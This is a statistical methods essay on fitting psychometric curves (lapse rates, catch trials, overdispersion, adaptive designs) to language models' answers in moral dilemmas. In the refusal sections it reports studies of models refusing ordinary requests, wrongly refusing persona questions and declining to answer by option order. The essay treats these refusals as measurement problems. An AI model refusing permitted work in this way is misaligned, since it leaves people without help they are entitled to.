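*The psychometric function* (Prins, 2012) confirmed that assuming no lapses biases the estimates, but did not reproduce the finding that letting the lapse rate vary in the fit removes the bias. Systematic errors remained in both thresholds and slopes. Prins's *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate* reports that they were worst when an adaptive method chose the test values. These errors arise when few or no trials lie where the curve has levelled off, because the data then contain hardly any information about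 the lapse rate, λ.

Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* shows that the lapse rate is hard to estimate without trials near the upper asymptote. It uses 3,000 simulated trials at five lower values, generated from a curve with a threshold of 0, a slope of 1 and no lapses. The most probable combination of parameters was a threshold of −0.29, a slope of 1.27 and a lapse rate of 6.6%, but curves with lapse rates of 0 and 10% fitted about equally well.

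The same thing would happen in the medicine example if the evaluator stopped at 100 people.

| Curve | n = 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lapses, slope 1, crossing point 100 people | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| λ = 0.30, slope 1.25, crossing point 20 people | 11% | 28% | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Up to n = 100, the two curves differ by less than two percentage points, so separating them would take thousands of answers at each value. At a million people, 100 answers would be enough to separate them. Palamedes Toolbox calls questions like the million-person one "free trials", meaning trials so easy that any error is almost certainly a lapse.

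Another remedy is to fit a single lapse rate to several conditions, so that the estimate uses more data. This assumes that lapses are equally common in every condition. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati and colleagues found that lapse rates differed between conditions in 17 rats that judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was fast or slow. The rats lapsed on 6% of trials with both flashes and clicks, 17% with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone. When the fit used one lapse rate for all three conditions, or capped the lapse rate at 10%, the rats appeared to combine the two senses better than is theoretically possible. This result disappeared when each condition had its own lapse rate.

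Informative priors, which specify before fitting which lapse rates are plausible, also help. But an evaluator may have little basis for choosing one for a newly released language model.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, and found that the curves of most frontier models were close to step functions. With curves this steep, nearly every value away from the step can be used to measure lapses, so λ is easy to estimate. Ignoring lapses is also especially harmful here, because a steep curve without a lapse term makes even one stray answer extremely improbable.

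### What counts as a lapse in a language model

Human observers lapse when they blink or press the wrong key. Several different things can keep a language model's choice rate from reaching 0% or 100%, and not all of them are strictly lapses.

Random sampling usually lowers the slope but doesn't change the asymptotes, because its effect fades as the log-odds grow. But the log-odds may stop growing. If a model's log-odds of acting level off at 3, its choice rate levels off at 100% at temperature 0, 95% at temperature 1, and 82% at temperature 2. An evaluator can identify this kind of plateau by changing the temperature or by reading the log-odds directly.

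Some apparent lapses come from the software that sorts the replies. In Huang's study, 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were flagged as refusals, but in 118 of them the model had engaged with the dilemma and only declined to put a moral question on a numerical scale. Counting such replies as "no" would create a λ unrelated to the model's choices.

Hedged answers, such as "it depends on the patients", are often not lapses. If a model hedges because the options seem evenly matched, it will do so mostly near its crossing point, so coding those hedges as "no" does not move the asymptotes.

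A model may also follow a fixed policy whenever a certain topic comes up. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help with breaking rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reasons against the rule but declined to help. A question about diverting medicine from its assigned patient could trigger a similar policy, and the answer would then not depend on n.

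Such a policy is systematic, but it can look random in pooled data. Suppose it makes a model always answer "no" in three of an evaluator's ten medical scenarios. The pooled curve levels off at 70%, suggesting a lapse rate of 30%, even though the model never lapses on the other seven scenarios. The low plateaus that Dong and colleagues found probably arose in much the same way, since models consistently rejected particular tools. Plotting each scenario separately would reveal the pattern.

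### Refusals as a separate outcome

The lapse terms assume that answers unrelated to the question occur at the same rate for every n. Refusals may not. An evaluator can allow for this by splitting the choice rate into two parts:

P(act | x) = (1 − r(x)) q(x)

Here r(x) is the probability that the model refuses, and q(x) is the probability that it acts if it answers. In the table, as n grows, the model becomes more likely to divert the medicine when it answers, but also more likely to refuse.

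| | n = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, r | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Acts if it answers, q | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Acts, with refusals counted as "no" | 12% | 24% | 40% | 51% | 53% |

The last row looks like the curve of a model with a high lapse rate. Separating the refusals recovers the slope of q, but that slope describes only the questions the model answered, and it might have answered the refused ones differently. At n = 10,000, the model acts in 53% of all replies, declines to act in 7% and refuses to answer in 40%. If it had been forced to answer, its rate of acting could have been anywhere between 53% and 93%.

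When refusals are rare, this uncertainty is small. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) excluded refusals from most of its tests. On 14,000 medical questions, the original Llama 70B refused 633 times and a version trained to be warmer refused 50 times. Leaving out even the 633 refusals can change a rate by at most 4.5 percentage points.

Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their analysis because of its refusals. In one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure amount came first. Neither the expected value of the gamble nor its spread explained the refusals. Discarding the refusals would leave 90% of the remaining answers in one order, so any preference for a position would no longer cancel out.

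An evaluator should therefore fit r(x) as a separate curve and test whether it depends on n, option order and scenario. With 100 replies at each end of the range, the test can only just detect a rise in refusals from 5% to 15%, so a non-significant result does not show that refusals are independent of n. A peak in refusals near the crossing point would suggest indecision, as with the people who skipped CNI dilemmas, so that is also worth checking.

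A refusal rate measured on one task may not apply to another. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models personas and found that the models wrongly refused 14.68% of questions about offensiveness on average, but only 1.37% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On the offensiveness task, the rate ranged from 0% to 87.36% across models.

Models also differ in the reasons they give for refusing. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons for 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason for 92% of its refusals. An ethical justification could reflect a judgement about the case, so it would be premature to classify every refusal as noise.

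Some evidence from models' activations supports treating refusal and moral judgement as separate decisions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the activation directions that correspond to each and found them distinct in every model tested, though only by a thin margin in Qwen. The paper warns that this alone does not show that refusal ignores moral content. Two decisions can correspond to different directions and still depend on the same facts about the question.

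### When lapses can explain everything

When γ + λ reaches 1, the curve is flat and the data cannot identify its slope parameter or crossing point. A fit to the medicine record of 10% "yes" at every n can therefore return any slope, including a very steep one.

The estimates become unreliable well before this limit. If γ and λ are both 0.45, the choice rate can rise by only 10 percentage points. Each answer near the crossing point then provides a hundredth as much information about where that point is as it would without lapses, so the evaluator needs 100 times as many answers for the same precision.

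High lapse rates can also hide real insensitivity. Here are two curves for a model whose choices depend only slightly on the number of people. Both have a crossing point of 100.

| Curve | n = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lapses, slope 0.2 | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| γ = λ = 0.36, slope 1 | 39% | 44% | 50% | 56% | 61% | 64% |

In the fit without lapses, the model is barely sensitive to the number of lives. In the fit with lapses, it weighs the number normally in 28% of its answers and ignores it in the other 72%. Reporting only the second fit's slope of 1 would make the model seem five times as sensitive as in the first fit, although the two curves are almost identical up to 10,000 people. An evaluator who includes lapses should therefore report the total rise, 1 − γ − λ, next to the slope.

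Questions about 100 million people could separate these two curves, but they would not help with a record that stays at 10% however large n gets. For that, the evaluator needs catch trials, which are questions with an obvious answer. They should keep the number, the topic and the answer format of the dilemma, and there should be one for each response:

- Patients recovered: the 100 patients due to receive the batch no longer need it, and n others will die without it. Should the hospital divert it?
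- Others recovered: the 100 patients will die without the batch, and the n others no longer need it. Should the hospital divert it?

The table shows how often a model would divert the medicine under three explanations of the flat 10%.

| Explanation | Dilemma, n = 100 million | Patients recovered | Others recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer is a lapse | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Crossing point at a million people | 98% | 98% | 10% |
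| The number has no weight, or a rule excludes the trade | 10% | High | Low |

A model that passes both catch trials responds to the question's content and can give either answer, so lapses are a poor explanation for its flat curve. Catch trials cannot distinguish indifference to numbers from a moral rule. Telling them apart requires pairs of scenarios, such as the killing and diversion cases.

Catch trials measure a model's lapse rate on a dilemma only if they provoke the same lapses as the dilemma. Pisupati and colleagues included "sure bet" trials, in which a light showed the rats where to find the reward. The rats made errors on about 1% of these, far below their lapse rates in the main task when they had only sight or only hearing to guide them. Similarly, a model that refuses to choose who dies may still agree to give spare medicine to people who need it. The error rate on catch trials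 is therefore better treated as a minimum for the lapse rate.

The number of catch trials matters too. In *Psychophysics with children*, each participant had 16 catch trials, and most made no errors. One error corresponded to a lapse rate of 12.5% and two errors to 25%, because someone who lapses still guesses correctly half the time. With only 16 trials, even a perfect score is compatible with a lapse rate of about a third. A language model can answer thousands of catch trials, but they should cover many scenarios.

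### Do lapses carry information?

Wichmann and Hill include lapses in their model only to keep them from biasing the estimates of threshold and slope, and note that psychophysicists are not interested in the lapses themselves. Having no interest in them would be a mistake if lapses depend on what is at stake.

*A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* derives such a dependence for its ideal agent, which incurs a larger penalty for information when the choice probability changes sharply between neighbouring values of x. If distinguishing cases is worthwhile for the agent, its best curve never reaches 0% or 100%. A standard fit records the remaining gaps as lapses, even though no separate process makes the agent ignore a question.

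Higher stakes make the agent's curve steeper and shrink these gaps. The next table shows parameters fitted to simulated choices, with 100 at each of 19 values.

| Stakes | Sensitivity | Lower lapse rate | Upper lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.81 | 20.8% | 20.9% |
| 40 | 9.05 | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| 80 | 11.60 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 160 | 15.84 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The crossing point stayed at the midpoint throughout. These figures illustrate the theory but are not evidence for it, because the theory's own equations generated the simulated choices. The proof also assumes that mistakes in either direction are equally bad, which is rarely true in a dilemma.

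"Higher stakes" means multiplying the payoffs at every value of x, not moving to a larger n on the same curve. In the medicine example, an evaluator could compare a version where patients without the medicine die with one where they spend an extra day in hospital. If a language model behaved like the ideal agent, its slope would be steeper and its lapse rate lower in the version where patients die. A lapse rate measured on trivial choices would then overestimate the rate on life-and-death ones. The theory seems more plausible for models that reason before answering, since a model that answers with a single token does about the same computation whatever the stakes.

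The experiments with rats provide direct evidence that lapses can depend on value. Lapses were more common in some conditions than in others, whereas slips in carrying out a decision should be equally common in all of them. The rats lapsed less on trials with both flashes and clicks, perhaps because these trials were easier to notice. To test this, Pisupati and colleagues added trials with both in which the flashes came at an uninformative rate. These were just as noticeable as the other trials with both, but the rats lapsed more on them.

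Pisupati and colleagues then made the reward for correctly reporting a fast series 1.5 times as large. The rats lapsed less often on the fastest series and just as often as before on the slowest. Reducing that reward had the opposite effect, again only on fast series. If inattention had caused the lapses, changing the reward should have affected both ends of the curve. They conclude that the rats sometimes chose the apparently worse option to learn more about its value, and did so less often when the better option had a larger reward. The increased-reward and reduced-reward groups had only three rats each, but a further experiment that changed the probability of a reward gave a similar result in five rats.

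*Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* reports that, in two monkeys, the outcome of one trial influenced the next choice more in sessions with more lapses (r = 0.49 across 89 sessions). If fatigue or loss of interest had caused the lapses, the monkeys should have learned less in those sessions. Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2025) point out in *The hidden (informational) value of lapses* that it remains unclear whether animals lapse to gain particular information or whether exploration just adds noise to their choices.

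Exploration in this sense is unlikely to cause lapses in a language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation, because the model has no later trial in which to use what it learns. But the formula that Pisupati and colleagues use for the rats' choices resembles the one for sampling tokens. Their formula turns the difference in value between two options into a probability, which never reaches 100% because the rewards are limited. A model with limited log-odds would produce the same kind of plateau.

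The plateau could then reflect what the model values. Suppose a model diverts the medicine at most 80% of the time when the n others are strangers from abroad and at most 95% of the time when they are local, with the same lower asymptote. If the two curves are fitted with one shared lapse rate, this difference has to appear as a change in slope or crossing point. Separate lapse rates would fit the curves correctly, but the difference would be counted as lapses even though it might come from how the model values the two groups. An evaluator could check by repeating both versions as catch trials in which the 100 patients no longer need the medicine. If the gap persists, the description of the others is affecting the answer even without a competing claim, perhaps by triggering refusals. If the gap disappears, the model is probably weighing the two groups differently against the patients.

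## Fitting the curve and designing the test

Fitting cannot recover a parameter that the questions did not test. Estimating lapse rates requires questions with obvious answers, and estimating a bias towards inaction requires mirrored frames, so an evaluator has to plan the fit before collecting any answers.

### Scale and levels

The evaluator first chooses a scale for the quantity, usually the logarithm for numbers of people, with a linear or power coding as a check. At this stage, the curve's width is easier to think about than its slope. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, define the width as the distance over which F rises from 10% to 90%, in the units of the quantity. For a logistic curve it is 4.39/β. With a slope of 3 per tenfold step, n has to grow about 29-fold to cover that distance. With a slope of 1, it has to grow about 25,000-fold,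 so a test that runs from 10 people to 1,000 would cover less than half of that width on the log scale.

A short pilot with widely spaced values, such as 1, 100, 10,000 and a million people, shows roughly where the choice rate changes. The main test then needs values of n at several points along the curve. For a logistic curve without lapses, answers at values where the choice rate is 50% are most informative about the crossing point, and answers where it is about 8% or 92% are most informative about the slope. Estimating the lapse rates requires values far out on both sides. In the simulations in *Fitting the psychometric function* (Treutwein and Strasburger, 1999), estimates of the lapse rate became less accurate when the threshold lay at 70–90% of the tested range, because the curve had too little room to level off.

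### The likelihood

Suppose the model acts in yᵢ of its mᵢ answers at the value xᵢ. If the answers are independent and all have the probability Pᵢ given by the curve, the probability of the whole record is

L = Πᵢ (mᵢ choose yᵢ) Pᵢ^yᵢ (1 − Pᵢ)^(mᵢ − yᵢ)

A maximum-likelihood search can get stuck on a local peak of L, so Marks and Vollberg started each fit of their choice data from roughly 5 to 15 random points as well as a default one, and kept the best result.

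A Bayesian fit multiplies L by a prior and rescales the product to give the posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters. Treutwein and Strasburger used priors to fit all four parameters of the curve at once. They answer the complaint that priors are subjective by pointing out that the alternatives contain priors too. Fixing the lapse rate at zero amounts to being certain that it is zero, and leaving it free treats absurd values as no less likely than sensible ones.

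The simulations covered 891 combinations of true values, with 200 sessions of 100 trials for each. Averaged over sessions, most threshold estimates differed from the true value by no more than 2% of the tested range. Estimates from single sessions were much less reliable, with standard deviations that sometimes reached 14% of the range. The prior favoured lapse rates below 5%, so higher true rates made the fitted slopes too shallow, as with Wichmann and Hill's limit of 0.06. Higher true rates also made the threshold estimates too high.

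Priors also affect the intervals. Kuss and colleagues compared Bayesian intervals with the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many artificial data sets and uses the spread of the estimates. They simulated experiments with 90 to 900 trials and checked how often a nominal 90% interval for the threshold contained the true value. The Bayesian intervals contained it 90–93% of the time, and the bootstrap intervals 71–86%. Kuss and colleagues gave both methods limits or priors that suited the true lapse rate, which made the test somewhat easier for both. In their worked example, the posterior for the lapse rate looked much like the prior even with 360 trials. They recommend always reporting the prior and posterior together, so that readers can see when an estimate comes mostly from the prior.

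### Checking the fit and comparing models

The deviance measures how far the fitted curve is from the data:

D = 2 [ln L(a separate rate for every level) − ln L(fitted curve)]

If the curve is right and the answers are independent, D should be close to the number of levels minus the number of fitted parameters. The medicine example has five levels, so fitting all four parameters leaves only one degree of freedom for detecting a problem.

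To find out which causes the data require, the evaluator can put them all into one formula and remove them in turn. With the noise s set to 1 and x for the logarithm of n,

P(act) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) σ(k + a·b + f·(w·x − C))

Here f is +1 in the diversion question and −1 in the stopping question, and a is +1 if "yes" means acting and −1 if "no" means acting. The coefficient b is the preference for "yes" on the log-odds scale. Setting a coefficient to zero removes its effect, so w = 0 removes the sensitivity to n and k = 0 removes the leaning.

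If a term's true value is zero, twice the drop in log-likelihood from removing it exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of experiments. Suppose a model acts in 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 of 100 answers at the five levels. Twice the drop from removing the slope is then 174, which rules out a flat curve, at least if the answers are independent. The 3.84 rule doesn't work for lapses, because lapse rates cannot be negative. The evaluator can instead simulate data from the model without lapses and see how large the drop usually is.

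### Slopes without an upper limit

Language models often answer so consistently that maximum likelihood cannot estimate the slope. Suppose a model answers "no" 100 times out of 100 at n = 100 and "yes" 100 times out of 100 at n = 1,000, and is just as consistent at the other levels. Statisticians call this separation. With the crossing point midway between the two levels, the likelihood is 0.26 for a slope of 10 and 0.99 for a slope of 20. It keeps rising towards 1 as the slope grows, so there is no best slope. The software will report the value it had reached when it stopped, or the upper bound that the user set.

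The data do provide a lower bound on the slope. A 95% likelihood-based interval excludes slopes below about 9, or below about 4.6 with only ten answers per level.

Penalised fits subtract from the log-likelihood an amount that increases with the slope, and a prior against extreme slopes has the same effect. Both produce a finite estimate, but the penalty or prior then sets its upper limit. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) reports that an older maximum-likelihood program crashed on 51 of 540 sets of human data because its estimates diverged, while the paper's Bayesian program fitted all of them. But the Bayesian program's default prior rules out any curve that rises from 5% to 95% over less than the gap between neighbouring levels. With levels one tenfold step apart, this limits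 a logistic slope to 5.9, so the default would exclude every slope that the example above supports.

A flat prior still favors some curves over others. When Kuss and colleagues drew logistic curves from a flat prior on the usual slope and intercept, nearly all of them were steep.

Adding levels between 100 and 1,000 is better, with the slope reported as "at least" some value if the model still switches abruptly. Huang similarly flagged yes/no curves fitted to saturated data and used the least reliable fits only for the direction of a bias, not its size. Token probabilities can also solve the problem, because log-odds are finite even when every sampled answer is the same. If the log-odds rise in a straight line from −9.2 at 100 people to +9.2 at 1,000, the slope is 18.4 per tenfold increase in the number of people.

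### A hundred answers to one prompt

The likelihood treats 100 answers to one prompt as 100 independent observations, but they are closer to one observation when the conclusion is about such dilemmas in general.

Psychophysicists have a milder version of this problem, which they call overdispersion. An observer's attention drifts, so the counts vary more than they would under a binomial distribution. Schütt and colleagues model this with a fifth parameter, η, between 0 and 1. Each block of m answers gets its own probability of acting, drawn from a beta distribution with mean P and variance η²P(1 − P). The variance of the observed rate is then 1 + (m − 1)η² times the binomial variance.

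| η | Independent answers that 100 repeats are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.93 | 1 |

In the human data that Schütt and colleagues analysed, η never exceeded 0.35. It can be much higher in language models because of differences between scenarios. The models that Dong and colleagues ran twice gave the same answers to 93–100% of the tool questions. If about half the answers at some level are "yes", 93% agreement corresponds to an η of 0.93, and asking the same question 100 times gives almost no more information than asking it once.

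*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) recommends asking each model each question several times, because a single answer cannot show whether a surprising result comes from random sampling or from a question that does not fit the curve.

An evaluator can compute uncertainty over scenarios with a bootstrap that draws whole scenarios with replacement, keeps all of each scenario's answers, and refits the curve every time. If two models answered the same scenarios, the analysis should also use the pairing, since a scenario with a high cost will probably raise both crossing points. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that a term for each group of related questions, such as all the hospital stories, is not enough to account for the pairing, so the fit needs a term for each individual question.

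### Ten steps that look like a gentle slope

Averaging over scenarios can also give the wrong slope. Suppose an evaluator writes ten scenarios with different costs, and the model applies a strict threshold in each. In one scenario it acts even for a single person. In the other nine it acts only when n exceeds 2, 8, 25, 60, 160, 400, 1,300, 5,000 or 90,000. The evaluator collects ten answers per scenario at each value of n and pools them across scenarios.

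| | n = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the model acts | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Logistic curve with slope 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

A logistic fit to the pooled answers has a slope of 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.19 if all 500 answers count as independent. The deviance is 1.7, below the expected value of 3, so the usual check detects no problem. The model looks only weakly sensitive to the number of people, although it always answers the same way within a scenario. Collecting more answers would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

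With cumulative normal curves, the effect has an exact formula. If every scenario has the slope s, and the crossing points are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the average curve is

P(act | x) = Φ( s(x − μ) / √(1 + s²τ²) )

As s grows, the pooled slope approaches 1/τ, which depends only on how far apart the thresholds are. A pooled logistic slope of 1 then corresponds to a τ of about 1.7 tenfold steps.

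Modelling overdispersion with a beta-binomial fit would not correct this, because it would widen the interval but leave the slope near 1. Schütt and colleagues simulated an observer whose threshold drifted during the experiment. The drift made the pooled curve up to 26% wider than the observer's curve at any one moment, and they counted the wider curve as correct. That is reasonable for summarising average performance, but it would be misleading in a value evaluation that reports the slope as sensitivity to lives. They also advise against pooling stimuli that may differ in difficulty, such as natural images, and this surely applies to moral scenarios.

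A hierarchical model gives each scenario j its own curve and assumes that the scenarios' parameters come from common distributions:

logit P(act | j, x) = βⱼ(x − αⱼ)

αⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

ln βⱼ ~ Normal(ν, ω²)

Rouder, Morey and Pratte (2015) recommend such models to psychologists who average over people and items because they know no alternative. The model is fitted to the raw answers, so the fit can reflect that every scenario in the example has either zero or ten "act" answers out of ten at each level. One shared curve gives these answers a log-likelihood of −257, whereas ten separate steps give a value near zero. The hierarchical fit will therefore find steep slopes within scenarios and attribute the gradual rise to τ.

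It can place each step only between two neighbouring levels, and the upper limit on the slopes still comes from the prior. Priors from other fields may be badly wrong here. For example, *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), which studies how grammatical patterns transfer between languages in language models, uses a half-normal prior with scale 1 for the standard deviation of its item effects, in log-odds. If the ten steps had slopes of 9, the equivalent standard deviation would be about 15, and that prior would push the fit towards shallow curves.

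In two of the ten scenarios, the response never changes within the tested range, so the estimated crossing points come largely from the assumption that crossing points are normally distributed. If the model never acts in some scenario because a rule forbids it, the fit would still estimate a crossing point somewhere above 10,000 people, even though none exists. A statistical model that lets some scenarios have no crossing point avoids this error, but finding out whether it is needed would require testing much larger values of n.

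The spread between scenarios also limits precision. With ten scenarios and a τ of 1.7, the 95% interval for the average crossing point extends by a factor of about 16 in each direction, however many answers the evaluator collects. Narrowing it to a factor of 2 would take about 120 scenarios. Using token probabilities would not help, because that removes only the sampling noise. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) used first-token probabilities to measure models' ratings of 78 dilemmas, but it still has at most 78 observations.

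### Adaptive choice of levels

An adaptive method uses the answers so far to choose the next value of n. If a model has a sharp step somewhere between one person and 100 million, asking about the midpoint of the remaining range on the logarithmic scale halves that range each time. Seven questions locate the step to within about 15%, but one stray answer sends the search into the wrong half.

Treutwein and Strasburger simulated a more forgiving search, which raises the value after a "no", lowers it after a "yes", and takes smaller steps as the answers start to alternate. Yes/no sessions averaged only 18 trials. The estimated thresholds were right on average, but the estimated slopes were too steep. The search is designed to place every trial at the threshold, and if all the trials were there, any slope would fit the data equally well.

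Bayesian adaptive methods test the value expected to reduce uncertainty the most, so their choices depend on which parameters the evaluator wants to estimate. In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared three of these methods in 30-trial experiments on simulated observers. QUEST+ reduces uncertainty about all four parameters together. Psi-marginal can concentrate on some of them and treat the rest as nuisance parameters. ALINE can also concentrate on a subset. It is a neural network, trained on simulated experiments, that both chooses the next value and estimates the parameters.

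All three methods did about equally well on the threshold and slope. On the guess and lapse rates (γ and λ), QUEST+ was clearly worse than the two methods that targeted them. ALINE was also less accurate on these rates when it targeted all four parameters, because the two pairs of parameters call for different test values. It tested values near the estimated threshold when targeting the threshold and slope, but extreme values, in effect free trials, when targeting the guess and lapse rates.

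The comparison supports targeting in general more than ALINE in particular, since Psi-marginal shared the advantage. ALINE's speed also helps little here. It chooses a value in 2 milliseconds instead of 20 or 70, but a language model usually takes longer than any of these to answer.

If an evaluator searches for the crossing point within only one frame of a dilemma, the result will also include the model's response bias. Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, criticise standard adaptive and fixed-level methods for assuming that thresholds depend only on sensitivity. An evaluator should therefore run a separate search in each mirrored frame of each scenario, then use the remaining questions for the flanks of the curve, the extremes and the catch trials.

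### Testing the design on simulated respondents

Before paying for any answers, an evaluator can try out the test on simulated respondents with known parameters:

1. Define several respondents, each with a different cause for the same flat curve.
2. Let their parameters vary between scenarios by about as much as in the pilot.
3. Generate the answers that the planned test would collect, and analyse them exactly as planned.
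4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. Record the average error of each estimate, how often the 95% intervals contain the true value, and how often the model comparison identifies the right cause.
5. Change the design wherever it fails, and run the simulation again.

The five respondents in the table all divert the medicine about 10% of the time in the ordinary question, for any n up to 10,000. The rates come from the combined formula. The last column gives the rate for the catch trial in which the 100 patients no longer need the medicine.

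| Respondent | Acting means "no" | Stopping question | n = 100 million | Patients recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards inaction (k = −2.2) | 10% | 10% | 10% | High |
| Prefers the word "no" (b = −2.2) | 90% | 10% | 10% | High |
| Favours the 100 patients at any n (C = 2.2) | 10% | 90% | 10% | High |
| Only lapses (γ = 0.1, λ = 0.9) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Crosses at a million (w = 3, C = 18, γ = 0.1) | 10% | 100% | 100% | High |

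Each respondent has a different pattern, so the full design can in principle tell all five apart. Without the stopping question, the respondent that leans towards inaction would look the same as the one that favours the 100 patients, and without the catch trial it would look the same as the one that only lapses.

Simulation also exposes errors in the analysis. Suppose the evaluator writes a new scenario for each of the five levels and collects 100 answers to each. A simulated respondent ignores n, but its rate of acting varies between scenarios with an η of 0.5. A test that treats the 500 answers as independent will find a significant effect of n in about 70% of the simulated experiments, instead of the intended 5%. Even with an η of 0.2, it will find one in 38%. Asking about every scenario at every level prevents these false positives, because a scenario that makes the respondent more willing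 to act then raises the rate equally at all five levels.

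## What would change in current value evaluations

FLIPACT, *OMIT the Action* and Huang's battery each vary some of the features that can distort an answer. Most value evaluations hold these features fixed or average over them. The existing answers are sometimes enough to separate the causes of a response, but when the design confounds two causes, only new questions can separate them.

### One dilemma in one wording

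Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas than GPT-4o. Their trolley prompt told the model that it knew the Trolley Problem, without describing the scenario, and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" When Himmelreich repeated the study, GPT-4o answered "yes" to that prompt 14% of the time, but 99% of the time when the question was "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" Two newer reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, answered "yes" 86–100% of the time with every wording. The gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models on the trolley dilemma therefore depends on the prompt.

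Most of GPT-4o's other replies to the original prompt were refusals or unclear answers, which Himmelreich counted separately and attributes to the advisory wording, "Should I". That cannot be the whole explanation, because a version that kept the advisory question but described the scenario in full got 100% "yes". The refusals seem to have depended on both an advisory question and an undescribed scenario, since changing either sentence was enough to avoid them.

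Calling the 99% utilitarian is also too strong, because a utilitarian thinks that pulling the lever is required, while many people who reject utilitarianism think that it is merely permitted. On the footbridge dilemma, switching to the question about permissibility raised the rate of "yes" by 85 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, 51 in o3-mini, 4 in o3 and none in GPT-4o, so no single correction could convert one kind of answer into the other.

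Separating the remaining causes requires new data. Five people are always on one track and one on the other, so there is no slope to estimate, and "yes" means acting in all four wordings of the main comparison. A "yes" rate of 99% could therefore come from weighing lives, a readiness to act or a preference for the word "yes". An evaluator would have to vary the number of people, reverse the question so that "yes" means not acting, and add a version in which the trolley will change tracks unless someone stops it.

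### Adding context to a dilemma

A second kind of test measures how a model's answers change when the story changes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) introduces Contextual MoralChoice, a dataset built from 302 dilemmas in which a model must either follow or break a moral rule. The variations add text that spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, describes the suffering vividly, or turns a stranger into a relative. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, ten for each combination of three question forms and two option orders. With the added text, nearly all the models became more likely to choose to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

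Averaging over the two option orders keeps a preference for the first option from being mistaken for a moral view, but it can also hide a real shift. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% before and after the change, so its measured shift is zero. If a model does this on half of the dilemmas, its average shift over all dilemmas will be half its average shift on the rest. Comparing the two orders for each dilemma would reveal this without collecting new answers from the model.

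Sauter and Schirmer also conclude that sensitivity to context does not depend on how strictly a model initially follows rules, because strict and lenient models shifted by similar numbers of percentage points. This conclusion could change if shifts were measured in log-odds. Going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81 to the log-odds, while going from 45% to 55% adds only 0.40. If each model's average rate applied to all its dilemmas, equal shifts in percentage points would mean that the stricter models reacted more strongly. If most dilemmas are instead near 0% or 100%, the average shift mainly reflects how many dilemmas the model changed sides on. Sauter and Schirmer calculate how many dilemmas the models changed sides on and how many were close to 50%, which is the right information for deciding between these interpretations.

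All three kinds of added text favour breaking the rule, so a model that goes along with whatever a prompt emphasises would produce the same result as one that cares about suffering or family. Adding a version with a sentence in favour of the rule, and another with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, would help distinguish the two. The rule-breaking option is also often the active one, as in "I kill the leader" against "I refuse to kill the leader", so part of the shift could come from a weaker reluctance to act. *OMIT the Action* shows how to build mirrored frames from such scenarios.

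The dataset keeps the outcomes and the number of people fixed, which makes a 10-point shift hard to interpret. If an evaluator stated the number of people saved and varied it, the shift could be expressed as a change in that number. For a model with a slope of 1 per tenfold increase, moving from 50% to 60% would be equivalent to multiplying the number by 2.5. For a model with a slope of 3, it would be equivalent to multiplying by only 1.4. The evaluator could then report how many strangers a relative counts for, and readers could judge whether that is too many. Some partiality is normal in people. In a survey of 132 people by Sauter and Schirmer, changing a stranger to a relative moved answers by 12 points, more than either of the other changes.

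### Moral Machine studies

The Moral Machine began as an online experiment about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. In each scenario, one of two groups must die, and the groups may differ in number, age, sex and other attributes. Takemoto later gave automatically generated scenarios of this kind to language models. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, the change in the probability of sparing a group when one of its attributes changes.

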